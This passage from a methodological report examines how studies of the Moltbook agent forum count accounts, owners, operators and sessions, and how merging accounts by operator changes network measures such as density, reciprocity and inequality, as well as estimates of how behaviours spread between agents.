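The table compares eleven counts, three of which come from datasets with longer windows. *MoltNet* (2026) covers roughly the first month, *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) covers 61 days, and *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) covers 78 days.

| Count | Unit | Window | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 1.5 million | account | launch to about 1 February | every registration | Wiz |
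| about 17,000 | owner | launch to about 31 January | people listed in the database as owners | Wiz |
| 20,894 | account | launch to 2 February | at least one post | Luo and colleagues |
| 17,745 | account | launch to 2 February | at least one post and a linked X handle | Luo and colleagues |
| 15,083 | account | 28 January to 8 February | a post or top-level comment in the crawl | Price and colleagues |
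| 46,872 | account | first twelve days | agents in a crawl of 51.7% of posts | Zerhoudi and colleagues, *Behind the Prompt* |
| 33,790 | account | 11 February | active that day | Zerhoudi and colleagues, *Form Without Function* |
| 120,811 | account | 27 January to 9 March | at least one post | Zerhoudi and colleagues, *Form Without Function* |
| 149,574 | account | about the first month | agents in the raw dataset | *MoltNet* |
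| 175,036 | account | 27 January to 29 March | agents found by the crawl, with or without a profile | *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* |
| 175,886 | account | 27 January to 14 April | agent profiles in the archive | *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* |

All of these figures except the 17,000 count accounts. The gap between 1.5 million and 20,894 comes almost entirely from the activity required for an account to be counted, since the two counts were taken at nearly the same date. The rise from 20,894 to 120,811 comes mostly from a time window that is five weeks longer, although the two crawls also differ.

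The counts of 15,083 and 46,872 accounts differ because the studies crawled different amounts of the site. Both cover about twelve days, but Price and colleagues collected 20,040 posts, while Luo and colleagues collected about 371,000, or 51.7% of the roughly 717,500 then on the site. The larger crawl has 18 times as many posts but only three times as many accounts, presumably because many of the extra posts came from accounts already counted. Growth of the site can't explain the gap, because Price and colleagues found 10,191 accounts that had posted by 8 February, about half as many as Luo and colleagues had found six days earlier. Price and colleagues describe their total as a lower bound.

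The number of agents in their crawl also depends on which activity is counted. Of 15,082 accounts, 10,191 posted, 8,923 commented and 4,032 did both. The published total is one higher, apparently because it includes the placeholder "unknown" for missing names. Almost a third of the accounts only commented, so a count of post authors would miss them. *Form Without Function* counts 120,852 agents, only 41 more than its number of post authors, which suggests that its total leaves out most accounts that only commented.

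The two largest crawls found almost the same number of accounts, although *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* has about nine times as many comments as the Observatory archive. Both have over 2 million posts, so they probably include most of the accounts that ever posted. But a screenshot of Moltbook's homepage in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows a registered total of more than 2.8 million agents, at a time when the site had fewer posts than it had by 29 March. The 175,036 accounts found by that date are therefore at most about 6% of the registered total.

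Two similar numbers can also measure different things. *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports 167,963 registered agents, a count taken from Moltbook's API in January or February. It also reports 23,980 posts, whereas Luo and colleagues had 86,497 by 2 February, so the agent count probably dates from the site's first few days. If so, it is the number of agents registered shortly before the total jumped to 1.5 million, and it is only by coincidence close to the number of accounts that crawlers had found by late March.

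### Eighty-eight agents per owner, or one

Wiz divided 1.5 million registrations by 17,000 owners to get 88 agents per person, and concluded that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". Zerhoudi and colleagues instead counted the X usernames in agents' profiles. They found 106,916 different usernames, all but eight of which had exactly one agent, and concluded that Moltbook had no bot farms and that each of these agents had its own independent human.

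The two ratios have different numerators. Let $C$ be the number of accounts that someone has claimed, $U$ the number that nobody has claimed, and $O$ the number of owners. Then

$$\text{Wiz's ratio} = \frac{C+U}{O}, \qquad \text{ratio among claimed accounts} = \frac{C}{O}$$

If most accounts remain unclaimed, the first ratio can be 88 while the second is close to 1.

None of these sources gives the number of unclaimed accounts at the time of Wiz's investigation, but we can estimate it. On 2 February, 17,745 of the accounts that had posted had a linked X handle, close to the roughly 17,000 owners that Wiz found. If each owner had about one agent, $C$ was around 17,000 or 18,000 and $U$ was about 1.48 million. About 99% of the registrations would then have had no recorded owner, and they would account for nearly all of the ratio of 88.

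Luo and colleagues give another explanation for the accounts that never posted. They write that Moltbook automatically creates an agent when a human owner registers, and that many owners never activated theirs. This is hard to reconcile with Wiz's database, which should then have contained around 1.5 million owners. It is plausible, though, that some people told an agent to join Moltbook and never followed the link to claim it. They would be operating agents but may not be among the 17,000 owners, so that figure isn't an upper limit on the number of operators.

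### How many accounts one researcher registered

Many of the unclaimed accounts may have come from one person, Gal Nagli, the head of threat exposure at Wiz. eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* reports that Nagli wrote on X that he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent. But *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he said he had his agent register 1 million. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) reports only that he could register a million agents in minutes.

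Wiz's write-up gives no figure for Nagli's accounts. It confirms that registration had no rate limit and that a simple loop could create millions of agents, so both of his figures are feasible. But Nagli is the only source for the 500,000, and the other figure attributed to him is twice as large. He may have registered more accounts after his post on X, or one of the reports may be wrong.

If Nagli's accounts were among the 1.5 million, removing 500,000 of them would reduce Wiz's ratio from 88 to 59, and removing a million would reduce it to 29. Neither ratio describes a typical owner, because one person who registers hundreds of thousands of accounts can produce a high average even if everyone else has a single agent. Nagli is also unlikely to have claimed all his accounts, since each claim required a post on X.

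### What the owners' handles can show

Zerhoudi and colleagues' finding is also weaker than it looks, because the instructions for agents in Moltbook's *SKILL.md* limit owners to "One bot per X account" to prevent spam. An operator who wanted to claim 100 agents would therefore need 100 handles, and each agent would appear to have a different owner. The eight handles with several agents suggest that Moltbook didn't enforce the rule perfectly, but the rule would produce the general pattern whether or not bot farms existed.

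People appear to have created some of the handles only to claim an agent. Li identified 18,651 owners' X accounts in the early data. Of these, 30.9% had no followers, and 6.7% had a handle of exactly five letters and eight digits, a pattern Li associates with automated account creation. Luo and colleagues retrieved 17,739 owners' X profiles and up to ten recent posts from each. In 6,989 cases (39%), they found nothing except, at most, the announcement claiming the agent.

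These signs mean that a new handle is weak evidence of a new person, but they don't show that one person held several handles. Someone with no interest in X could open an account to claim a single agent, and someone who only reads or replies would look the same in Luo and colleagues' data, which exclude replies.

Zerhoudi and colleagues report a much higher proportion of empty profiles, with 71.1% of handles having a default picture and no biography. Their data were probably missing some pictures and biographies that the profiles had on X. They report that 98.8% of handles have the default picture, which leaves about 1,300 with a picture of their own. But Li counted 3,536 owners with at least 100 followers, and few people with that many followers keep the default picture.

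The handles also cover only some of the accounts. *Form Without Function* has 120,811 post authors but 108,490 agent profiles, so at least 12,321 authors (10%) have no profile that could show an owner. In *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, 8,496 of the 175,036 agents have no profile. If Moltbook had deleted accounts as spam, the missing profiles would include many of the accounts most likely to share an operator. Accounts that registered but never posted, like those Nagli says he created in bulk, are mostly missing from both datasets.

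Agent names give a rough idea of how much hidden common ownership could change the count. Li grouped agents whose names became identical after removing trailing numbers and common suffixes such as "bot" and "ai". Of 22,020 agents in the initial data, 6,823 fell into 1,448 groups of three or more. If each group had one operator and every other agent had its own, there would be 16,645 operators, 24% fewer than the number of accounts. That probably overstates the reduction, because unrelated people can choose similar names. One of the largest groups, with 125 agents, is "Gpt". But the method would also miss any operator who gave every agent a completely different name.

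### The effective number of operators

A count of operators gives someone with one account the same weight as someone with 500,000. The effective number of operators takes the size of their holdings into account. If operator $i$ holds a share $p_i$ of the accounts, then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The sum in the denominator is the probability that two accounts drawn at random, with replacement, have the same operator. When ten operators hold equal shares, this probability is one in ten and the effective number is 10. When shares are unequal, the effective number is lower than the actual number of operators. Ecologists use the same formula to measure species diversity, and economists use it to measure market concentration.

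Suppose a forum has 1,000 accounts, of which one operator holds 500 and 500 other people hold one each. There are 501 operators, but

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{0.5^2 + 500 \times 0.001^2} = \frac{1}{0.2505} \approx 4$$

If 250 people held two accounts each instead of 500 people holding one, the number of operators would fall from 501 to 251, but the effective number would still be about 4 because it depends mainly on the largest holdings. Researchers should report both numbers, because neither can be worked out from the other.

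This property is useful when most operators are unknown, because one large share is enough to set an upper limit. If one operator holds a third of all accounts, the sum of the squared shares is at least $(1/3)^2 = 1/9$, so the effective number can't exceed 9, however many other operators there are. This limit applied to Moltbook's registrations if Nagli's 500,000 accounts were part of the 1.5 million. If he held a million of the accounts, the limit was 2.25.

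The effective number of operators can be much smaller than the raw count, as in Li's name groups. The five largest groups have 167, 166, 133, 125 and 75 agents. If each group had one operator, there would be 16,645 operators, but the effective number would be between about 1,800 and 3,600, depending on how the remaining agents are distributed among the smaller groups.

Although 99.99% of handles had one agent, the effective number could still vary widely, because a tiny share of handles can hold a much larger share of agents. If the eight exceptions had two agents each, the effective number would be about 107,000. But the data contained 1,574 more profiles than handles. If every profile had a handle and one of the eight accounted for nearly all of that surplus, the effective number would be only about 4,600.

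The effective number also depends on whether the shares are of registrations, posts or comments. Nagli's accounts could dominate the registrations but have no effect on an effective number based on posts, if they never posted. Shares of comments are more relevant to a study of conversations. If Li is right that one person ran the four accounts that wrote 32.4% of the comments in the first part of the study, the effective number of operators for all comments in that part is at most about 9.5. The effective number of operators differs from the effective sample size, which depends on how similarly one operator's accounts behave.

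### Coding agents on GitHub

Moltbook has far more accounts than known operators, but in other settings one account can represent many operators. The AIDev dataset contains pull requests (proposed changes to code) that coding agents made on the code-hosting site GitHub. Hundreds of thousands of these pull requests come from a handful of products. The same data can therefore describe a handful of agents or a very large number of them, depending on the unit.

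Neither the number of products nor the number of pull requests is a good estimate of the number of sessions or operators. One session can open several pull requests, and a developer can use several sessions to revise one. Sessions that never lead to a pull request do not appear in a dataset of pull requests. A company with 200 developers may count as one operator or 200, depending on whether the researcher treats the company or the individual developer as the operator.

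Accounts are a less useful unit on GitHub than on Moltbook. Some coding products open pull requests through a bot account that serves many customers, so counting accounts merges thousands of operators into one. Others work through the developer's own account, which puts the agent's work and the developer's under one identity. A study that pooled several products and counted accounts would be using different units for different products.

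The effective number is also useful here, but only if it is clearly labeled with the unit it counts. Suppose one product made 80% of the pull requests in a dataset. The effective number of products would be at most about 1.6, even if tens of thousands of developers had used that product and none had made more than a few of the requests. The effective number of operators could still be in the thousands. A low effective number of products means that one product's design could shape most of the data, but it doesn't mean that a few people made the decisions.

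### Thirty thousand agents at once

In September 2026, Anthropic gave a figure of about 30,000 agents running at once. This is a count at one moment, so it belongs with the estimate of 1,100 running Moltbook agents rather than with the millions of registrations. To compare it with a count over a day or a month, a researcher needs to know how long the agents run. When the number of running agents is roughly steady,

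$$\text{average number running} = \text{number started per unit of time} \times \text{average running time}$$

By Little's law, the average number of agents running at once equals the rate at which they start multiplied by their average running time. With 30,000 agents running at once, an average running time of eight hours would mean about 90,000 starts a day, and an average of ten minutes would mean about 4.3 million. Two companies could therefore report the same number of concurrent agents even though one starts almost 50 times as many a day as the other.

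The law also implies that the number of agents running at once can rise without any increase in the number of tasks. If agents take on longer tasks and their average running time doubles, the number running at once doubles too, provided users start agents at the same rate.

If every session consisted of a parent agent and ten subagents, 30,000 model instances would make up about 2,700 sessions. The definition of "running" can make a similar difference, because a session may spend hours waiting for a person to approve its next step. Counting waiting sessions would raise the total, although no model is producing anything in them. A single operator can also run many sessions at once, so the 30,000 instances could belong to almost any number of operators up to 30,000.

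## How the interaction network changes when accounts are merged

A record of comments also shows who replied to whom, and researchers usually study that pattern as a network. Marin and Wellman (2009), in *Social Network Analysis*, define a social network as a set of nodes tied by one or more types of relations. In most studies of Moltbook, the nodes are accounts and the relation is a comment. If account $i$ comments on something account $j$ wrote, the comment gives a directed edge from $i$ to $j$.

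A few standard measures describe such a network. A node's in-degree is the number of different nodes with an edge to it, and its out-degree is the number of different nodes it has an edge to. If there are $n$ nodes and $m$ directed edges, leaving out any edge from a node to itself, then

$$\text{density} = \frac{m}{n(n-1)}, \qquad \text{reciprocity} = \frac{\text{edges with an edge in the opposite direction}}{m}$$

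When a researcher decides that several accounts belong to one operator and merges them, the network's density and reciprocity can both change. Density is the share of possible edges that exist, and reciprocity is the share of edges that have a matching edge in the opposite direction.

### From accounts to operators

Let $A$ be a table of numbers in which $A_{ij}$ is how often account $i$ replied to account $j$. Let $S$ be a membership matrix, with a row for each account and a column for each operator, containing 1 where the operator runs the account and 0 elsewhere. The merged network, in which each operator is a single node, is

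$$M = S^{\top} A\, S$$

The entry $M_{pq}$ is the total number of replies from operator $p$'s accounts to operator $q$'s accounts. The diagonal entry $M_{pp}$ counts the replies that operator $p$'s accounts made to one another. Merging keeps the total number of replies the same but moves some of them onto the diagonal, which is excluded from density and reciprocity calculations.

Suppose Ana runs accounts A1, A2 and A3, Ben runs B1 and B2, and Carla runs C1. There are six replies: A1 to A2, A2 to A1, A2 to A3, A1 to B1, B2 to A3, and C1 to A1. With rows for the operator who replied and columns for the operator who received the reply, in the order Ana, Ben, Carla, the merged network is

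$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Half of the replies turn out to be Ana replying to herself.

| Measure | By account | By operator |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 6 | 3 |
| Edges between different nodes | 6 | 3 |
| Density | 6/30 = 0.20 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Reciprocity | 2/6 = 0.33 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

Reciprocity doubles when accounts are merged by operator, but the two figures are based on different replies. By account, the only mutual pair is A1 and A2. Both belong to Ana, so merging moves their exchange onto the diagonal, where it no longer counts. By operator, the mutual pair is Ana and Ben, because A1 replied to B1 and B2 replied to A3. None of Ben's accounts answered the account that had written to it, and Ben may not have known that Ana operated both A1 and A3. A researcher who calls this a mutual exchange is therefore assuming that he knew.

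Merging can also lower reciprocity. Without B2's reply, reciprocity is 2/5 among accounts but 0 among operators, because the only accounts that replied to each other both belong to Ana.

Researchers have to recalculate degrees after merging accounts, because the merged degrees aren't always the sum of the separate ones. Ana's three accounts have in-degrees of 2, 1 and 2, but Ana has an in-degree of 2 because only Ben and Carla replied to her.

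Many studies delete accounts' replies to themselves before building the network, which leaves part of an operator's activity out of the diagonal of $M$. The membership matrix assigns each account to a single operator throughout. If control passes to someone else, as it did when the impostor took over Ash, the researcher has to split the account's record at that date before merging.

Standard network software can merge several nodes into one. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, used it to map Moltbook's communities, with each community contracted into a single node. An algorithm identified the communities from replies by looking for sets of accounts with unusually many ties to each other. An operator's accounts might never interact, so this method can't replace evidence about who runs each account.

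### From accounts to sessions

Researchers can calculate the merged network from the account network and a list of operators, but splitting an account into sessions takes more data, because they need to know which session wrote each post and reply.

Suppose A1 had two sessions and every other account had one. In the morning session, A1 wrote the posts that A2 and C1 answered, and in the afternoon session it replied to A2 and B1. If each session is a node, the network has seven nodes but still six edges, so density falls from 0.20 to 0.14. Reciprocity falls from 0.33 to 0, because A2 replied to the morning session but received its reply from the afternoon session.

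Two sessions can reply to each other only if they overlap in time, because a session that has ended can't reply. If every agent opened a new session each half hour and closed it after a minute, most pairs of sessions would never overlap, and reciprocity between sessions would be close to zero even for two agents that answered each other every day. OpenClaw's heartbeats normally continue one main session, so those agents' replies would still count as reciprocal. Reciprocity by session therefore depends partly on how operators schedule their agents, which makes it a poor measure of how sociable the agents are.

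### How wrong nodes distort a network

*Revisiting the foundations of network analysis* (2009) argues that network analysis is appropriate only if the researcher has chosen the right representation for the problem. Several studies have tried to measure how much a wrong choice distorts the results.

Wang (2012), in *Measurement error in network data*, simulated six types of error in an online social network and an academic citation network: missing nodes, spurious nodes, missing edges, spurious edges, wrongly merged nodes and wrongly split nodes. The study examined four measures of individual nodes, including degree and eigenvector centrality, which gives a node a high score if its neighbours have high scores. Most of the errors distorted these measures more in networks with more clustering and more skewed degrees, meaning that a few nodes have far more ties than the rest. Wang found that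 the fragility of a measure depended on how it was calculated, whereas earlier research had suggested that measures using the whole network were the most fragile.

In the Moltbook comment network that Price and colleagues built, the average account had commented on posts by about eight others, and the busiest had commented on posts by 3,473. Because degrees are so skewed, node-level measures, such as rankings of the most influential accounts, are likely to be sensitive to merging.

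Fegley and Torvik (2013), in *Has Large-Scale Named-Entity Network Analysis Been Resting on a Flawed Assumption?*, studied co-authorship networks of scientists. They started with about 3.17 million biomedical authors whom an algorithm had told apart with an estimated accuracy of about 98%. They then introduced errors step by step until each distinct combination of surname and initials counted as one person. This split authors whose names appeared in more than one form and merged authors who shared a name.

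| Measure | Authors told apart | Surname and initials |
|---|---|---|
| Number of authors | 3.17 million | 2.18 million |
| Average number of co-authors | 16.8 | 24.9 |
| Global clustering coefficient | 0.265 | 0.066 |
| Degree assortativity | 0.763 | 0.060 |
| Average shortest path | 5.88 | 4.49 |

The global clustering coefficient is the share of connected triples, such as a person and two of their co-authors, that form a triangle. Degree assortativity is the correlation between the degrees of the nodes at either end of an edge. Fegley and Torvik found that false merges caused most of the distortion, while false splits had relatively little effect.

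Merging two people into one node can lower its clustering, which is the share of pairs of its co-authors who have worked together. Suppose two people each have ten co-authors who have all worked with one another, and the two circles have nobody in common. Each person's co-authors form 45 pairs, all linked. If a researcher merges the two people, the combined node has 20 co-authors, who form 190 pairs, of which only 90 are linked. Clustering falls from 1 to 0.47. The merged node also has twice as many ties as either person had. With enough such errors, the distribution of ties per node looks more like a power law, in which a few nodes have enormous numbers of ties. Fegley and Torvik think ambiguous names cause part of the power law that researchers often report for scientific collaboration.

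Counting by account may not be safe, because it treats one operator's accounts as separate. These false splits could matter much more on Moltbook than in author networks. An author usually has only a few name variants, which never write a paper together, whereas a Moltbook operator can run hundreds of accounts that reply to each other all day. The warning about false merges applies better to Moltbook. If a researcher merged the 125 agents in Li's "Gpt" name group and they actually belonged to 125 people, the merger would create a busy node that linked many unrelated conversations.

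Researchers must also decide which accounts to include. Kossinets (2006), in *Effects of missing data in social networks*, simulated missing data in a scientific collaboration network and found that the choice of network boundary, or a cap on the number of ties recorded for each node, could dramatically alter estimates for the network as a whole.

Some network measures depend more than others on which accounts are included. Price and colleagues' comment network has 14,067 accounts and 109,032 edges, for a density of 0.00055. If they had included all of the roughly 1.5 million accounts then registered, almost all with no edges, the density would have been more than 10,000 times smaller. Reciprocity would have stayed the same, because an account with no edges changes neither the numerator nor the denominator.

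### Two networks from one set of accounts

Price and colleagues define an agent as any account that can post, comment or vote, but they could only include accounts that had visibly posted, commented or received a comment, because Moltbook's interface doesn't show who voted. They built two networks from the same crawl.

In the co-participation network, two accounts are linked if both have posted in the same submolt. The network has 10,191 accounts and about 32 million links, or 62% of all possible links. Most of these links come from the forum's main submolt, m/general. A submolt where 8,000 accounts have posted produces about 32 million links on its own, even if none of those accounts ever read another's post.

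In the comment network, an edge runs from an account that commented on a post to the account that wrote it. This network is less than a thousandth as dense as the co-participation network. Both networks use accounts as nodes, so the difference comes almost entirely from what counts as an edge.

To limit the influence of m/general, Price and colleagues gave each link from a submolt with $k$ posting accounts a weight of $1/(k-1)$. They looked for communities among the 100 accounts with the highest total weights and found five. One consisted of fourteen accounts promoting Nano, a cryptocurrency with the ticker symbol XNO, under names such as XNO_Scout and XNO_Advocate_Bot. Nearly every pair of these accounts was linked.

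This community could be fourteen enthusiasts with a shared interest, but if one operator runs all fourteen accounts, it is a single node whose links to itself belong on the diagonal of the adjacency matrix. Price and colleagues don't say who runs the accounts. The similar names and dense links are weak evidence of a single operator. Anyone promoting Nano has a reason to put XNO in an agent's name, and fourteen strangers who each posted once in the same small submolt would also be completely connected.

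Link weights are a further problem because they depend on the number of accounts in each submolt. Suppose one operator posts in a submolt from fourteen accounts, and two other people post there from one account each. With sixteen accounts, every link has a weight of 1/15, or about 0.07. If the researcher then merges the fourteen accounts and adds up their links, the operator has a link of 0.93 to each of the other two people, whose link to each other stays at 0.07. If the researcher merges the accounts before building the network, the submolt has only three participants, and every link has a weight of 0.5. Merging first seems better for a study of shared interests, because running fourteen accounts doesn't make an operator's interest fourteen times as relevant.

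Merging accounts may also completely change which communities appear in the network. *Measuring the effect of node aggregation on community detection* (2020) reports that communities found at different levels of aggregation can range from fully aligned to completely independent. Researchers who find communities among accounts therefore can't conclude from that alone that the operators form similar ones.

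### Why one study finds 1% reciprocity and another 20%

Price and colleagues report a reciprocity of 0.954% for their comment network, which works out to 520 mutual pairs of accounts. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, studied the site's first three and a half days and found 19.7%, about twenty times Price and colleagues' figure. Holtz also considers this low, since researchers have found 30% to 70% in some human online networks. Hou and Ji describe reciprocity as suppressed but don't give a percentage in their text. They compared Moltbook with randomly rewired networks in which every account kept its in-degree and out-degree, and found that mutual ties among groups of three accounts were rarer on Moltbook.

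| Study | What creates an edge | Accounts | Edges | Density | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | a comment on a post, or a reply to a comment | 5,981 | 70,145 | 0.0020 | 19.7% |
| Hou and Ji | a comment on a post, or a reply to a comment | 17,417 | 161,320 | 0.0005 (calculated from their counts) | no percentage in the text |
| Price and colleagues | a top-level comment on a post | 14,067 | 109,032 | 0.00055 | 0.95% |

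All three studies use accounts as nodes, so the unit of analysis can't explain the gap. The definition of an interaction could explain much of it. Suppose Ana's agent writes a post, Ben's agent comments on it, and Ana's agent replies to the comment. Holtz counts an edge in each direction, which makes the two accounts a mutual pair. Price and colleagues collected only top-level comments, so their network contains Ben's comment but not Ana's reply. In their network, two accounts are mutual only if each left a top-level comment on a post by the other.

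Replies to comments are rare on Moltbook, but they could account for much of the network's reciprocity. Holtz reports an average of 0.07 replies per comment, or about 8,000 replies among the 115,031 comments collected. The difference between the numbers of directed and undirected edges implies that the network has 6,899 mutual pairs. If most of the replies each completed a different mutual pair, they would explain nearly all of the reciprocity that Holtz found, but the published figures don't show how many did.

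Coverage matters as well, because an edge only counts as reciprocated if the researcher has collected both directions. If the true reciprocity is $r$ and the crawl catches each edge independently with probability $q$, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx q\,r$$

Price and colleagues collected only about 3% of the site's posts, so a measured reciprocity of 1% could easily come from a forum where agents answer each other fairly often. If they had sampled posts at random and each mutual pair had commented on only one post in each direction, a true reciprocity of 20% would have appeared as about 0.6%. This isn't an estimate of the true figure, because their sample wasn't random and some pairs commented on each other's posts more than once. They describe their reciprocity as a lower bound, partly because they could retrieve at most 100 comments per post. Holtz's limit was 1,000.

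Density is even harder to compare between crawls. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) reports a density of 0.011 from only 3,050 posts, twenty times the density in Price and colleagues. The paper's density and average degree imply a network of about 380 accounts. In a network that small, an account with four ties is connected to about 1% of the others, so the high density mostly reflects the size of the sample.

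Researchers also have to decide whether every comment counts as an interaction. Holtz found that 34.1% of all messages were exact copies of others. One advertisement for a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke, appeared 2,050 times. If each copy was a comment on a post by a different author, this one text created 2,050 edges, or about 3% of the network. A researcher could count a comment as an edge only if it responds to the post's content. That would lower density and probably raise reciprocity, since few agents have reason to answer an advertisement.

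### What merging could change on Moltbook

Merging accounts by declared owner would barely change these networks, because Moltbook allows only one bot per X account and so nearly every declared owner has a single agent. This merge therefore provides little evidence about what a network of real operators would look like.

Merging accounts by their real operators could most affect the finding that agents specialise. Price and colleagues scored accounts as hubs, which comment on the posts of important authorities, and as authorities, whose posts attract comments from important hubs. The top twenty hubs and top twenty authorities had no account in common, which they take as confirmation of strong role separation. But an operator who posts from one account and comments from another would appear in the network as two specialists.

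Li attributes four accounts to one person. Two of them, EnronEnjoyer and WinWard, rank sixteenth and eighteenth among hubs, while the other two, MilkMan and SlimeZone, are outside the top twenty. If merging EnronEnjoyer and WinWard roughly added their scores and left other accounts' scores unchanged, the combined account would rank fifth. Merging all four would therefore change the ranking of leading commenters, but it wouldn't make that person an important author of posts.

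Much of the specialisation arises simply because many accounts acted only once. In the crawl, 73% of accounts either only posted or only commented. But 46% of all accounts made just a single post or comment, so they couldn't have done both. These accounts make up almost two thirds of the apparent specialists. Merging would make some of them part of operators with a more even mix of posts and comments if they belong to operators with several accounts, but it would change nothing if each belongs to a different person who tried the site once.

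Merging accounts could also change the measured inequality of participation. Researchers often measure this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 if one participant contributes almost everything. Price and colleagues report 0.601 for posts. Suppose ten accounts each wrote five posts, and one operator runs six of them. The Gini coefficient is 0 by account but 0.40 by operator, because one operator wrote 30 posts and four others wrote five each. A limit on how often each account can post gives heavy users a reason to spread their posts over several accounts, so 0.601 may understate how concentrated posting is among operators. It would overstate concentration if a few people ran the small accounts and each posted as much in total as the busiest accounts.

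### Removing suspicious accounts

Some researchers delete accounts that look coordinated instead of merging them. In *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, Lu and colleagues treat each thread as a group consisting of the post's author and everyone who commented within a 60-minute window. The 49,519 groups had an average of 9.93 members, and the number of groups each account joined had a Gini coefficient of 0.863.

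They then looked for what they call puppets among 174,458 active accounts, using four detectors.

| Detector | What triggers it | Accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | more than 847 posts in three months | 410 |
| Bursts | at least three consecutive posts less than a second apart | 98,504 |
| Copied content | posts with very similar text, from one account or several | 80,960 |
| Synchrony | more than ten accounts posting in one thread within five seconds | 27 |

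At least one detector flagged 115,232 accounts, or 66.1%. Nearly all of these came from the detectors for bursts and copied text, neither of which shows that two accounts share an operator. A burst is a pattern within a single account, and an account can trigger the copied text detector by repeating itself. Fast, repetitive posting is weak evidence of deception on a forum meant for software agents. The number of accounts flagged for bursts is also surprisingly high, given that almost half of the accounts in Price and colleagues' smaller crawl acted only once.

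After the removal, the average group size fell to 5.54 and the Gini coefficient to 0.781. Lu and colleagues conclude that bots had inflated the apparent connectivity without adding cohesion. But removing members makes most groups smaller, whether or not those members are bots. If flagged accounts had made up 66.1% of every group, an average of 9.93 would have fallen to about 3.4. A useful comparison would be to remove the same number of accounts at random and see how far the average size falls. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their data fit two explanations. Bots may have damaged otherwise cohesive groups, or they may have been the main source of the group interactions.

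They also tested whether the result depends on how many detectors an account has to trigger before they remove it.

| Accounts removed | Number removed | Gini coefficient afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.926 |
| flagged by at least three detectors | 32 | 0.917 |
| flagged by at least two | 64,605 | 0.890 |
| flagged by at least one | 115,232 | 0.855 |

Inequality stays high at every threshold, which supports the claim that flagged accounts aren't its only cause. But it falls with each step, and removing just 32 accounts produces about an eighth of the total fall. Before any removal, the test has a Gini coefficient of 0.926 and an average group size of 5.21, while the main analysis has 0.863 and 9.93, and this difference isn't explained. Because 5.21 is below even the main analysis's average of 5.54 after removal, the test can't confirm that group size fell by almost half.

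Even perfect removal would not show the network by operator, because removing an account deletes every reply it gave or received, including replies from accounts that nobody suspects. Merging keeps those replies and assigns them to the operator. In the example with Ana, Ben and Carla, removing Ana's three accounts leaves no edges, because every reply involved at least one of them. Merging her accounts leaves three edges and shows that Ben and Carla both replied to her.

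The two methods also give different group sizes. If ten accounts take part in a thread and Ana runs six of them, removal leaves a group of four, while merging leaves five. Researchers can use removal to measure how much of the recorded activity remains without the suspicious accounts, although it can't show what the other agents would have done in their absence. They can use merging to study how many parties took part and who answered whom, but they need to know which accounts belong together. Lu and colleagues' detectors mostly identify accounts that look suspicious individually, so merging the 115,232 flagged accounts would still require finding out which ones share an operator.

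## How estimates of cascades change with the unit

Researchers also use records of interaction to study cascades, in which a behaviour, message or failure passes from unit to unit. For example, one agent may read a slogan in a post and repeat it in its own post. The reproduction number is the average number of new units that each affected unit passes the behaviour to. When this number is above 1, each round of spread tends to be larger than the last, until few unaffected units remain.

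### Reconstructing a cascade

Platform records seldom show that one agent copied another, so researchers have to infer it. They first choose the event that counts as adoption, such as the first time an account posts a particular slogan. The best events are ones agents rarely produce without copying. If two accounts post the same random string of characters, it almost certainly has a common origin, but two unconnected accounts can easily both mention Python.

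Next, the researcher decides who passed the behaviour to each adopter. One simple rule is to choose the most recent of the earlier adopters whose posts the new adopter has commented on. An adopter with no such source starts a new cascade. The researcher then measures each cascade's size (the number of units it affected), its depth (the number of steps in its longest chain) and its reproduction number.

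The choice of unit affects every step of estimating a cascade. An account's first use of a slogan may not be its operator's first. When looking for a source, a researcher who counts operators can explain what one account did by pointing to a post that another account with the same operator had read.

Suppose operator A has ten accounts, and one of them, a1, passes a behaviour to the other nine and to b1, which belongs to operator B. Then b1 passes it to c1 and d1, which belong to operators C and D.

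| Measure | By account | By operator |
|---|---|---|
| Units newly affected in each generation | 1, 10, 2 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Growth from one generation to the next | 10, then 0.2 | 1, then 2 |
| Size | 13 | 4 |
| Depth | 2 | 2 |

The spread looks very rapid and then dies out when counted by account, but looks slow but growing when counted by operator. Three transmissions are far too few to establish a trend in the operator count, however.

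Averaging over the whole cascade doesn't help, because the result is always below 1. Every unit except the first has one source, so a finished cascade of $n$ units has $n-1$ transmissions and an average of $(n-1)/n$. Researchers can leave out the last generation if it hasn't had time to pass the behaviour on. The average is then 12/11, or 1.09, by account and 3/2, or 1.5, by operator. Counting by account gives a larger burst but a lower average, because nine of A's accounts passed the behaviour to nobody.

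Accounts are the right unit for counting how many identities on the forum displayed the behaviour. But A's other nine accounts provide almost no evidence about whether the behaviour can spread to independent parties.

Merging accounts can also change a cascade's depth. A chain from a1 to a2 to a3 to b1 has three steps by account but one by operator. Merging can also lengthen a chain. If a1 passes a slogan to b1, and b2 later passes it to c1 with no visible sign of where b2 got it, there are two one-step cascades by account but a single chain from A to B to C by operator. That chain is real only if the slogan got from b1 to b2, perhaps through a shared memory file or the person who runs both.

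The error is larger still if a researcher treats each post as a new case. *When Agents Talk* describes a message beginning "Karma for Karma" that appeared on Moltbook once at 04:24 on 31 January, 199 times in one minute at 15:49, and 4,999 times in one minute at 16:06. All the posts came from two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, which probably had one operator, but a plot of posts over time would look like an epidemic.

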